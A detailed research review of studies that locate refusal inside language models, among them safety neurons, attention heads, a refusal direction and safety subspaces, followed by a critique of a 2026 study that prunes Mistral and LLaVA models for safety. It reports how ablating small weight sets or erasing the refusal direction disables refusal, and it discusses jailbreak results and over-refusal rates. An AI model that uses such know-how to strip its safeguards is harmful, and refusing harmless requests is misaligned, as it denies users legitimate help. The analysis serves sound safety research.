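Li and Kim's superficial safety alignment hypothesis could explain why refusal needs so few weights. If a model already has the knowledge and reasoning ability to fulfil a harmful request, safety training only has to teach it when and how to refuse. General alignment is harder, because a good answer to an ordinary request can take many forms.

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of components should be enough for refusal. Li and Kim tested this by sorting a model's neurons and input channels by whether they matter only to safety, only to ordinary ability, to both, or to neither. The safety-only group made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing it from the Llama 3 model raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered average accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%.

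This supports the claim that refusal depends partly on a small, specialised set of weights, but it doesn't rule out other changes from alignment. Orgad and colleagues found that alignment makes the weights behind harmful responses more distinct, which suggests that it also affects how the model produces harmful answers. The hypothesis also depends on the model having been capable of harm before alignment, and the pruning experiment does not test how much of that capability remains afterwards.

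Li and Kim report that freezing 7.5% of the components preserved safety while the model learned new tasks, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Li and Kim froze whole neurons and channels, whereas Wei and colleagues froze individual weights, so fine-tuning could still change the other weights in the same neurons. The two groups may also have trained their models differently enough to explain the disagreement.

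### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons instead of individual weights. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B with SFT and then trained them for safety with DPO. To test which neurons could restore safety, they replaced the activations of selected MLP neurons in the SFT version of each model with those from the DPO version as the SFT version generated answers.

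Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the MLP neurons, reproduced over 90% of DPO's effect on the main safety test. On HarmBench, which uses a different set of harmful requests, the reported scores imply that it reproduced 71% to 82% of the effect. Replacing the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are already common in pre-trained models and that alignment makes use of them. But their form of DPO only rescaled the neurons' activations and left the underlying matrices unchanged, so it couldn't have built new neurons. The experiment shows that existing neurons are enough for safer behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary alignment works by using existing neurons.

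About 15,000 of the safety neurons were also among the most important neurons for helpfulness. When the researchers replaced the activations of these shared neurons in the safety-trained model with those from a model trained for helpfulness, the safety-trained model became more helpful but less safe. Safety training and helpfulness training seem to require different activations from the same neurons.

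Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron differently, as any single row or column of a matrix, including those in attention. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's internal state on every harmful request in a sample. Removing about 0.5% of the neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Removing the same number at random raised the rate by only about two points. So even this version of Mistral, which many researchers regard as only instruction-tuned, has some refusal that pruning could weaken or strengthen.

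In the same work, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues strengthened refusal by training only the safety neurons on 50 examples of refusals. Averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral and from 98.8% to 5.3% in the pre-trained version of Llama 2 7B. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics did not fall. Fifty refusals are unlikely to have erased what these models knew about harmful subjects, so a drop of over 90 percentage points is possible without much loss of harmful capability.

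The neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found were mostly in the earlier layers, and the sets for different languages usually overlapped by less than 30%. A search that uses only English requests will therefore miss some of the neurons involved in refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) extends this work to the newer Qwen3-8B, where disabling safety neurons raised attack success by about 26% on average across languages.

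### Attention heads and a single direction

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered the smallest share of weights, in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Changing one attention head in Llama-2-7B-chat, which they count as 0.006% of the weights, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%, and changing three raised it to 72%. The 0.006% figure appears to cover only one of the head's four matrices, which has about half a million weights. All four matrices would make up about 0.03% of the model's weights.

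The effect also depended on how the heads were altered. For heads chosen across a whole dataset, disrupting how they weighted earlier tokens raised attack success by more than 60 percentage points on average, but reducing their output to almost nothing raised it by two points or less. If refusal needed the output of these heads, nearly removing that output should have weakened refusal too. One explanation is that disrupted heads pass misleading information to later layers, while other parts of the model can compensate for heads with almost no output. The experiment therefore shows that altering a few heads can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal is stored in them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds refusal concentrated in a few heads, and examines whether training could spread it over more of them to make jailbreaks harder.

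In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied activations instead of weights. In each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the residual stream that strongly affected refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

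"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" scored refusal and harmful content separately, which makes it useful evidence that harmful behaviour survives alignment training. After the refusal direction was erased, the models stopped giving standard refusals and also wrote answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. Erasing the direction didn't teach the models anything about the requests, so they must already have been able to write those answers. With the direction erased, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of HarmBench requests without its default safety instructions and 23% with them.

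Later work finds that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can do so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model is unable to help. Each kind has its own direction, but the directions share a common core, and steering along any of them has a similar effect on how often the model refuses.

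### Why the counts differ

| Work | What the researchers changed | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Individual weights | Under 3% of weights | Refusal lost |
| Wei and colleagues | Ranks | About 2.5% of ranks | Refusal lost |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and input channels | 1.3–1.4% | Refusal weakened |
| Chen and colleagues | Activations of MLP neurons | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons | Most of the safety gain restored |
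| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Rows and columns of matrices | About 0.5% of neurons | Refusal weakened |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three attention heads | 0.018% of weights | Refusal weakened |
| Arditi and colleagues | One direction in activations | 1 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2 7B | Refusal lost or induced |

These percentages measure different quantities. One study defines a neuron as a single activation, another as a row or column of a matrix, and Wei and colleagues as a single weight. The number of weights involved can also differ greatly from the number of components. For example, permanently erasing one direction would take only a rank-one change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream, but could alter nearly every weight in those matrices.

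A behaviour is also generally easier to break than to restore. If refusal requires the model to recognise a harmful request, pass that information on and begin a refusal, disrupting any one step is enough to stop it. Chen and colleagues had to reproduce every step that safety training had changed, so it makes sense that they needed more neurons.

Where researchers find refusal also depends on which parts of the model they search. Chen and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, and Zhou and colleagues only attention heads. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues searched both and found 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention. Both this and Wei and colleagues' result for the MLPs could be true, despite the apparent conflict, if the MLPs contain fewer of the components involved in refusal and also share fewer of them with other abilities. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives a reason to expect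 both attention heads and MLP neurons to matter. An attention head can detect which part of a request is harmful, whereas an MLP neuron can only transform a signal that is already there.

### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that recognising harm and refusing are also distinct inside the model, each with its own direction. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it represents the instruction as harmful. The paper also notes that a model can refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless.

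The harmfulness signal appears at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't show whether a change has damaged a model's recognition of harm or only how the model uses that recognition. Likewise, a pruned model could refuse more often because it recognises harm better or because it refuses more readily whatever the request, though in the second case it would probably also refuse more harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the two signals as a weakness, and trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

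The two signals may also come from different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the refusal direction in the final OLMo-3-7B model with its closest equivalent before post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance. The paper contrasts this with 0.999 for the model's representation of moral content, but that figure compares checkpoints within pre-training. The fairer comparison is with the moral representation before and after SFT. Its similarity was 0.757, so it still changed much less than the refusal direction.

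Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights of an aligned Llama 2 model with those of the pre-trained model, and it remained almost as safe. Attention may therefore already detect harm after pre-training, and later training may connect this information to refusal. This explanation fits Qwen and Gemma less well, since Kissane and colleagues found that chat training strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in those models.

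### No separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no set of directions that is specific to safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the pre-trained weights from the aligned weights and identified the directions in which alignment had changed the matrix most. Several proposed defences assume that the subspace spanned by these directions is specific to safety.

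They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the change that lay in this subspace. This part preserved more of the effect of both kinds of training than random subspaces of the same size did, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have mattered mainly for the harmful training. The advantage over random subspaces was not always equal for the two kinds of training. In Llama 2 7B, keeping half of the directions raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 2.61 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with about 2.1 for random directions. Mathematics accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.25 for random directions.

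In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change in the subspace. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. They also compared the main directions in which alignment, harmful training and mathematics training changed the weights. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should have overlapped most, because both change safety, in opposite directions. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The results were similar when they used DPO for the safety training.

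These results are compatible with a sparse set of refusal weights, because a sparse set of weights need not act within a small subspace. Three per cent of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is about 503,000 weights, or 123 per row. If those weights are scattered, their combined effect will usually reach every output direction, so no smaller subspace contains it. Conversely, a change along a single direction can involve every weight in the matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues searched for subspaces and did not test sparse sets.

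Ponkshe and colleagues also studied how training changes the weights, whereas pruning tests which weights a finished model needs. Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions and write helpful answers as well as to refuse. The largest weight changes may mostly reflect this general learning, even if refusal depends on a few weights that changed only slightly. To isolate safety, they trained models only on safe answers, but that training would still have taught a pre-trained model how to answer questions.

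The conflict with Wei and colleagues' ranks is more direct, since a set of ranks does define a linear subspace. However, Wei and colleagues chose ranks by how the model processed refusals, excluded those that ordinary answers needed, and tested the rest by removing them from a fixed model. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that particular directions can strongly control refusal in a fixed model, but they found no evidence for a subspace that affects only safety and keeps that role as the model continues to train. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment supports that more cautious view. Likewise, an unsafe subnetwork that pruning finds in a finished model may not stay in the same place after further training.

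## Pruning Mistral models to remove unsafe responses

In April 2026, Si and colleagues published a study that used pruning to make models safer, whereas most researchers who located refusal did so by disabling it. They argue that unsafe subnetworks left over from pre-training, or "unsafe tickets", survive SFT and RLHF, so a rare or adversarial prompt can reactivate them. If that is right, removing these subnetworks should stop the unsafe answers, and the remaining network, or "safety ticket", should otherwise work as before.

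Pruning suits this argument because it gives the model no new examples to learn from. If a model answers more safely after losing some of its weights, it must already have been able to do so, and the lost weights must have made its answers less safe. Si and colleagues found that pruning, without retraining, led to safer answers in every model they tried: six language models from four families, a compressed version of one of them, and LLaVA, which also accepts images.

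### How the method works

The method has four stages and starts with the model's own answers, because a prompt that a public dataset labels unsafe may still get a safe answer from this model. Si and colleagues gave the model a set of unsafe prompts, cut its answers off at 50 tokens, and sorted them into safe and unsafe using Llama Guard 4 and a list of refusal phrases. They then grouped each set into 32 clusters by meaning and took one representative answer from each cluster. The choice of which weights to prune therefore depends on about 64 short answers, or 3,200 tokens.

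Si and colleagues mention only unsafe prompts for this stage. If they used no others, the safe answers are also replies to harmful requests, and many must be refusals. The method would then contrast compliant answers with refusals, rather than harmful text with ordinary text, and would probably make the model refuse more often in general.

In the second stage, Si and colleagues give each weight two Wanda scores, one on the unsafe answers and one on the safe ones. In the third, they divide the unsafe score by the safe one and use these ratios to rank the model's components, each of which is one matrix in one layer. They standardise the ratios within each matrix and add up the top 10%. They interpret a high total as a sign that the matrix is disproportionately active in unsafe answers.

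That interpretation doesn't follow from the procedure as described. Suppose a tenth of the weights in one matrix have a ratio of 2 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each top weight gets a standardised score of (2 − 1.1)/0.3 = 3. In another matrix of the same size, a tenth of the weights have a ratio of 1.02 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The mean is 1.002 and the standard deviation is 0.006, so the top weights again score 3. The two matrices tie, although the second hardly distinguishes unsafe answers from safe ones, because standardising discards the size of the difference and keeps only the shape of the distribution. Summing the scores instead of averaging them also favours larger matrices.

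In the fourth stage, Si and colleagues pruned the model in two ways. Greedy pruning removes the top-scoring 10% of weights from the highest-ranked matrix, recomputes all the scores and repeats. Beam search prunes each of the five highest-ranked matrices in a separate copy of the model, then tries up to five further pruning steps from each copy. It keeps the best five of the resulting 25 or so versions and repeats the process from those. Both searches stop once they have removed at least 3% of the weights. Si and colleagues then chose a final version by its unsafe rate and its utility on a separate set of ordinary conversations.

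To compare the copies, beam search uses the loss on held-out safe and unsafe answers:

$$L = L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Si and colleagues write that they keep the copies with the highest *L*, but this would have the opposite of the intended effect. A copy with a safe loss of 1.1 and an unsafe loss of 3.0 still predicts safe answers well and has become bad at unsafe ones, as intended, but its *L* is −1.9. A copy with those two losses swapped has an *L* of +1.9. The search therefore has to minimise *L*. The mistake is presumably only in the text, since the published results would be hard to explain if the program had maximised *L*.

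Unlike greedy pruning, beam search measures how each cut changes the model's predictions, which should compensate for a poor ranking of the matrices.

### Results for Mistral-7B

The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and harmful requests from HarmBench, with three sampled answers to each request. Si and colleagues counted 137 unsafe answers before pruning and 7 after pruning with beam search. These counts match their reported rates if there were 600 answers in all. The seven all concerned misinformation or disinformation. On CatHarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, unsafe answers fell from 188 to 9.

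| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety-first prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| One-pass pruning | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The fall in unsafe answers is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 18.0% to 27.8% for the unpruned model and 0.33% to 2.33% after beam search. Beam search produced only three fewer unsafe answers out of 600 than greedy pruning, a difference that could be chance. Si and colleagues' sensitivity tests gave an unsafe rate of 1.67% in one test and 2.17% in two others with what appear to be the same default settings, so repeated runs can differ by as much as the two searches do. Greedy pruning took under eight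 minutes on one GPU, and beam search took 41 minutes.

Both searches kept far more of the model's utility than one-pass pruning, which spreads its cuts uniformly. Choosing where to prune and recomputing the scores during pruning evidently matter a great deal.

The DPO comparison is weak because Si and colleagues trained for only one pass over a public preference dataset and used LoRA, which adjusts small matrices added to the model instead of its full weights. More extensive preference training might have achieved more than this modest gain. Circuit breaking eliminated unsafe answers and kept the model's utility on ordinary prompts, but the model then refused every harmless request worded to look suspicious.

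The safety-first prompt, a published method called goal prioritisation, contains an instruction to put safety before helpfulness and two worked examples. It adds 775 tokens to every request and raises the response time from 35 to 81 milliseconds. The model scored higher on utility with the prompt than after pruning, but it also over-refused more. The prompt brought the unsafe rate to zero without removing any weights. This complicates the unsafe-ticket theory, because a low unsafe rate can't show on its own that anything harmful has been removed from the model.

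Pruning lowered the utility score by nearly a point out of ten and doubled over-refusal from 22.7% to 46.0%, although Si and colleagues report "minimal utility loss". It prevented about 22 unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests and added about 23 refusals per 100 harmless ones. Ordinary users would notice fewer refusals than that, because the harmless requests in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones.

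Si and colleagues also had the judge model, Gemma 3 27B, rate the answers to these harmless requests that look suspicious. The average rating was 7.71 before pruning and 7.73 after, although the pruned model declined twice as many requests. The judge apparently rates a polite refusal about as highly as a real answer, so the ratings don't reflect how unhelpful a refusal is to a user who wanted help.

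### Other models and jailbreaks

Si and colleagues applied beam search with the same settings to two larger Mistral models, Nemo (12 billion weights) and Small (which they list at 23 billion), and to a version of Mistral-7B that stores each weight in 8 bits. An appendix adds models from three other families.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
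| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B (SimPO) | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Pruning cut unsafe answers by at least three-quarters in every model, but it also lowered utility. The trade-off was better in the larger Mistral models than in Mistral-7B. In Nemo, for example, pruning lowered the unsafe rate by 20 percentage points and raised over-refusal by less than 8. Circuit breaking had almost no effect on either of the larger models, which is strange because it removed every unsafe answer from Mistral-7B. It may have needed different settings for the larger models. The safety-first prompt again brought the unsafe rate to zero with higher utility than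 pruning, but it raised over-refusal to 41.7% in Nemo and 61.3% in Small.

The Llama 3 result is the most favourable to Si and colleagues. They say that further training with SimPO, a relative of DPO, had broken this model's safety alignment. After pruning, it gave fewer unsafe answers and also refused fewer harmless requests, so a general shift towards refusing can't explain the improvement. The model may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But its utility also fell further than any other model's, so it may have become worse at writing answers of all kinds, including harmful ones. Its refusal rate on harmful requests would help to decide between these explanations, but Si and colleagues report that rate only for Mistral.

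Pruning also made jailbreaks less effective. Before pruning, four automated attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time. Afterwards AutoDAN succeeded 0.67% of the time, TAP 13.5%, GCG 17.5% and PAIR 21.8%, so the pruned model could still produce unsafe answers. In PAIR and TAP, a language model writes and refines the attack prompts. Si and colleagues used Mistral-7B for this, and a more capable attacker might do better. Their description of the attacks names only the original Mistral-7B as the target. If they built the prompts against that model and reused them on the pruned one, the figures overstate how well the pruned model would withstand attacks designed for it.

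### More refusals or less harmful answers

Si and colleagues compared the loss on each token before and after beam search to find out what pruning had changed. The two models had nearly identical loss on the words of unsafe prompts. On unsafe answers, the pruned model had a much higher loss at the first token and at some later words specific to the dangerous subject. Its loss was lower on typical refusal phrases, and the refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

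By a rough estimate, nine-tenths of the drop in Mistral-7B's unsafe responses comes from the model refusing more often. Before pruning, it answered 44.3% of requests, and about half of those answers were unsafe (22.8% of all requests). After pruning, it answered 6.8%, and about a sixth of those answers were unsafe (1.17% of all requests). If pruning had changed only the refusal rate, the unsafe rate would have fallen to about 3.5%. The remaining tenth of the drop might mean that pruning made the answers themselves less harmful, or only that the model still answered the milder requests.

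So pruning may have removed weights that work against refusal, rather than weights the model needs to write harmful content. The increase in loss at the first token fits this explanation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues obtained a comparable improvement in Mistral by training a few neurons on fifty refusals, without removing any weights. Testing the pruned model with refusal switched off would help distinguish the two explanations, but Si and colleagues report only jailbreak tests.

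The effect seems at least somewhat selective, strengthening refusal more where refusal was appropriate. Pruning raised the odds that Mistral-7B would refuse a harmful request from about 1.3 to 1 to about 14 to 1, an elevenfold increase, while the odds of refusing a suspicious-looking harmless request only tripled. This comparison is crude because the two sets of requests differ in more than harmfulness.

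Si and colleagues also conclude that pruning doesn't impair the model's ability to recognise unsafe inputs. Their evidence is that the loss on the prompts didn't change, but this loss measures how well the model predicts the wording of a request. The pruned model could predict the wording just as well while representing the request's harmfulness less clearly. Comparing the harmfulness direction before and after pruning would be a more direct test.

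### Which matrices lost weights

Pruning affected only two kinds of matrix, the attention output projections and the second MLP matrices. It affected 18 output projections and 9 MLP matrices in Mistral-7B, 30 and 14 in Nemo, and 43 and 21 in Small, so about two-thirds of the pruned matrices in each model were output projections. Both kinds of matrix write directly into the residual stream, and Si and colleagues infer that they contribute significantly to unsafe behaviour.

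The scoring method itself might produce this pattern. A weight's score depends almost entirely on the input to its matrix. The query, key and value matrices and the first part of the MLP all take the residual stream as input. The attention output projection instead takes the attention heads' outputs, and the second MLP matrix takes the activations of individual neurons. These head and neuron activations may differ more unevenly between kinds of text than the residual stream does. If so, the method would pick out the output projection and the second MLP matrix for any pair of text types. Running it on two harmless types, such as recipes and sports reports, would show whether the pattern is related to safety.

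The number of pruned weights is also uncertain. The dimensions that Jiang and colleagues give for Mistral-7B imply about 16.8 million weights in an output projection and about 58.7 million in a second MLP matrix. Pruning a tenth of each of the 27 matrices would therefore remove 83 million weights, or about 1.1% of the model, but the search was supposed to stop at 3%. Perhaps the search pruned some matrices more than once, or the final version came from an earlier point in the search. Output projections make up two-thirds of the matrices but would account for only about 36% of the removed weights.

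Even the lower figure of 83 million weights is more than a thousand times the size of the sets that Orgad and colleagues pruned in a model of similar size. It is a small fraction of the whole network, but a set this large could easily include weights unrelated to unsafe answers. The word "ticket" also fits loosely, because the winning tickets that Frankle and Carbin found were a small fraction of the original network, while the "safety ticket" is 97% to 99% of it.

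### Missing controls

Si and colleagues report no random-pruning control. The right control would remove a random tenth of the input channels from the same 27 matrices, so that the pruned models differed only in which channels they lost. If this reduced unsafe answers nearly as much, the scores used to select channels would have contributed little. General damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the beam-pruned model still answers ordinary prompts reasonably well. But pruning these particular matrices might make the model more likely to refuse, regardless of which channels are removed.

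The method may not isolate a precise set of weights. When Si and colleagues varied the share of a matrix that they pruned at each step, the unsafe rate was 7.50% with steps of 1%, 1.67% with 10%, 3.83% with 15% and 5.00% with 20%. They explain that steps of 1% are too small to change the model's behaviour and that large steps damage it. If a distinct unsafe subnetwork existed and the search always ran until it had removed 3% of the weights, small steps should find it at least as accurately as larger ones. However, they may have stopped the search before that point in this test.

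All the unsafe rates in these sensitivity tests correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 600, as in the main HarmBench test. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Si and colleagues chose the step size, answer length and number of clusters using the same requests as in the final evaluation. If so, 1.17% is slightly optimistic. They did check the pruning prompts for overlap with HarmBench, and found moderate similarity in wording but no near-duplicates.

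Another problem is that Llama Guard 4 labels both the answers that guide the pruning and the answers that test it. Any kind of harm it misses will be absent from the pruning data, so pruning might leave that harm untouched, and the measured unsafe rate would not show this. But the classifier's errors can't plausibly explain the whole improvement. Ignoring false alarms, if the true rate of unsafe answers had stayed the same, Llama Guard's detection rate after pruning would have to be only about 3.5%, compared with 69% on Meta's own test set.

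The list of refusal phrases is harder to dismiss, because pruning makes such phrases more likely. Some of the pruned model's answers may count as safe because they begin with an apology or a warning, even though they go on to give harmful content. The 84% agreement between Llama Guard and a second judge, GPT-5 mini, doesn't show whether this happens, because Si and colleagues don't report agreement separately for pruned and unpruned models. Grading the same answers with StrongREJECT would be a useful check.

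### Whether Mistral-7B-Instruct counts as aligned

The unsafe-ticket claim is about what survives alignment training, so it matters whether these models had any. Si and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They list Mistral among aligned models in their abstract, but later attribute the 22.8% unsafe rate to deploying pre-trained models "without safety alignment".

Mistral AI, the French company that developed the model, supports the second description. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* presents the instruct model as a quick demonstration that the pre-trained model is easy to fine-tune, and says it has no "moderation mechanisms". The *Model Card for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407* repeats the warning for Nemo.

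The model may still have had some preference training. When Mistral AI released version 0.2 in December 2023, it wrote in *La Plateforme* (2023) that it had been combining "the most effective alignment techniques", including DPO. The announcement covered several models and did not specify which had gone through DPO. The stated purpose was to make the models easy to control and pleasant to use, and DPO does not make a model safe unless the preferred answers are the safe ones.

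Mistral AI instead left safety largely to the developers who build on its models. For the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, Jiang and colleagues proposed an optional four-sentence system prompt asking for careful and ethical answers. With it, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test, and its score on a standard conversation benchmark fell only from 6.84 to 6.58. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* documents a setting that adds this prompt automatically. More recently, in *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the company advises developers to declare moderation rules in their requests or use a separate classifier.

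Jiang and colleagues also found that the first version could classify prompts and answers as acceptable or unacceptable when asked. Of the items it called acceptable, 99.4% were. So a model with no dedicated safety training could recognise harmful content and, with a suitable prompt, refuse to produce it. Version 0.2 is a different model, but if it shares this ability, pruning may have had the same kind of effect as the prompt, making the model act more consistently on a distinction it could already draw.

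Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is therefore best described as instruction-tuned, which is also how Orgad and colleagues treat the Mistral model they tested. Its unsafe answers are weak evidence about what safety training fails to remove, because it probably had little such training. Among the models that Si and colleagues pruned, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Gemma 7B are better evidence, although Si and colleagues describe both as only weakly aligned. Before pruning, both gave far fewer unsafe answers than Mistral. Pruning reduced these further and cut the success rate of most jailbreaks by about half or more. These results support the idea that an aligned model can still contain weights whose removal makes it safer. Pruning had a serious drawback in Gemma, however, where over-refusal reached 65%.

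### Whether the behaviour came from pre-training

Si and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the unsafe behaviour came from pre-training. The unpruned model labelled "Base" in their tables is the instruction-tuned version, and none of their experiments uses a model that has only been pre-trained.

The assumption is reasonable. Mistral AI took its pre-training data from the open web, and NVIDIA, which trained NeMo jointly with Mistral AI, acknowledges in the model card *Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct* that the training data contains toxic language and unsafe content. The models almost certainly learned facts about dangerous subjects from this data, but their willingness to share those facts on request could have come from instruction tuning, in which nearly every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked.

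Computing the same scores on the pre-trained version of Mistral-7B would show whether the same channels stand out before instruction tuning. A stronger test would be to prune those channels from the pre-trained model and then repeat the instruction tuning. If the tuned model gave far fewer unsafe answers than one tuned without pruning, and followed ordinary instructions equally well, the behaviour would have depended on something pre-training left in those channels. If it gave just as many, instruction tuning might have created the behaviour, or rebuilt it in other weights.

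## LLaVA and other vision-language models

Si and colleagues also pruned LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images as well as text. Its developers took a finished language model and trained it further to work with images. When LLaVA gives an unsafe answer, the original language model might already have given the same answer, or the visual training may have weakened the refusal that used to prevent it.

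### The parts of LLaVA

Like most vision-language models, LLaVA consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors. The connector, a small network, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens. The language model, here Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, processes the converted vectors together with the question and writes the answer. According to Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, the language model holds 95.7% of the weights, the image encoder 4.0% and the connector 0.3%.

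Developers usually train a vision-language model to match images with text first, then fine-tune it on instructions about images. The second stage uses the SFT loss, with the image as part of the prompt. Most examples ask the model to describe a picture or answer a question about it, so little in the loss preserves refusals. This stage normally updates the language model's own weights and can therefore also change how the model responds to plain text.

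### Inherited behaviour and lost safety

Comparing the language model before and after visual training, on the same text and without images, helps separate the two causes. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* for LLaVA-v1.5, an earlier version built on the open chat model Vicuna, and for MiniGPT-v2, which uses Llama 2 7B Chat. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer. They also retrained LLaVA after removing examples that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

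| Model | Harmful requests answered under a simple jailbreak | Unsafe questions answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B, cleaned data | 73.3% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B, cleaned data | 63.5% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
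| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

The smaller Vicuna model already answered 69.4% of harmful requests under the jailbreak, so LLaVA probably inherited most of its 78.3% rate. On unsafe questions asked directly, the rate rose from 9.5% for Vicuna to 26.5% for LLaVA, so visual training was responsible for most of LLaVA's rate. The visually trained models also answered more of the harmless questions, which suggests that they had become more likely to answer any question. Cleaning the data reduced the damage to safety, but by less than half in most cases.

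Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data more thoroughly. They started with Llama 2 Chat 7B, which had extensive safety training, and removed every example whose text or image a classifier judged unsafe. After visual training, the average attack success rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 68% to 19.6%, while the model's other language abilities hardly changed. Visual training can therefore weaken refusal even without harmful examples. The effect may be smaller in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, because Mistral had less safety training to begin with.

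Some of this loss seems to occur in particular layers. Earlier work identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 as especially important for recognising and refusing harmful requests. When Lee, Kim and colleagues froze these layers during visual training, the model lost less of its safety. Freezing layers 15 to 31 helped less, although visual training had changed the model's internal states more in those layers. These freezing results are better evidence of where safety is lost than the size of the changes alone. However, freezing layers 6 to 14 mainly protected against harmful text and helped much less with requests that included images.

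Images seem to cause a further problem. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models inside them and labelled 1,800 answers by hand. All three gave harmful answers more often than their language models. For LLaVA-v1.5, the difference was 27.5 percentage points under jailbreaks and 6 points without them. Under jailbreaks, a blank white image led to more harmful answers than a relevant picture, so an image does not have to contain anything harmful to have this effect.

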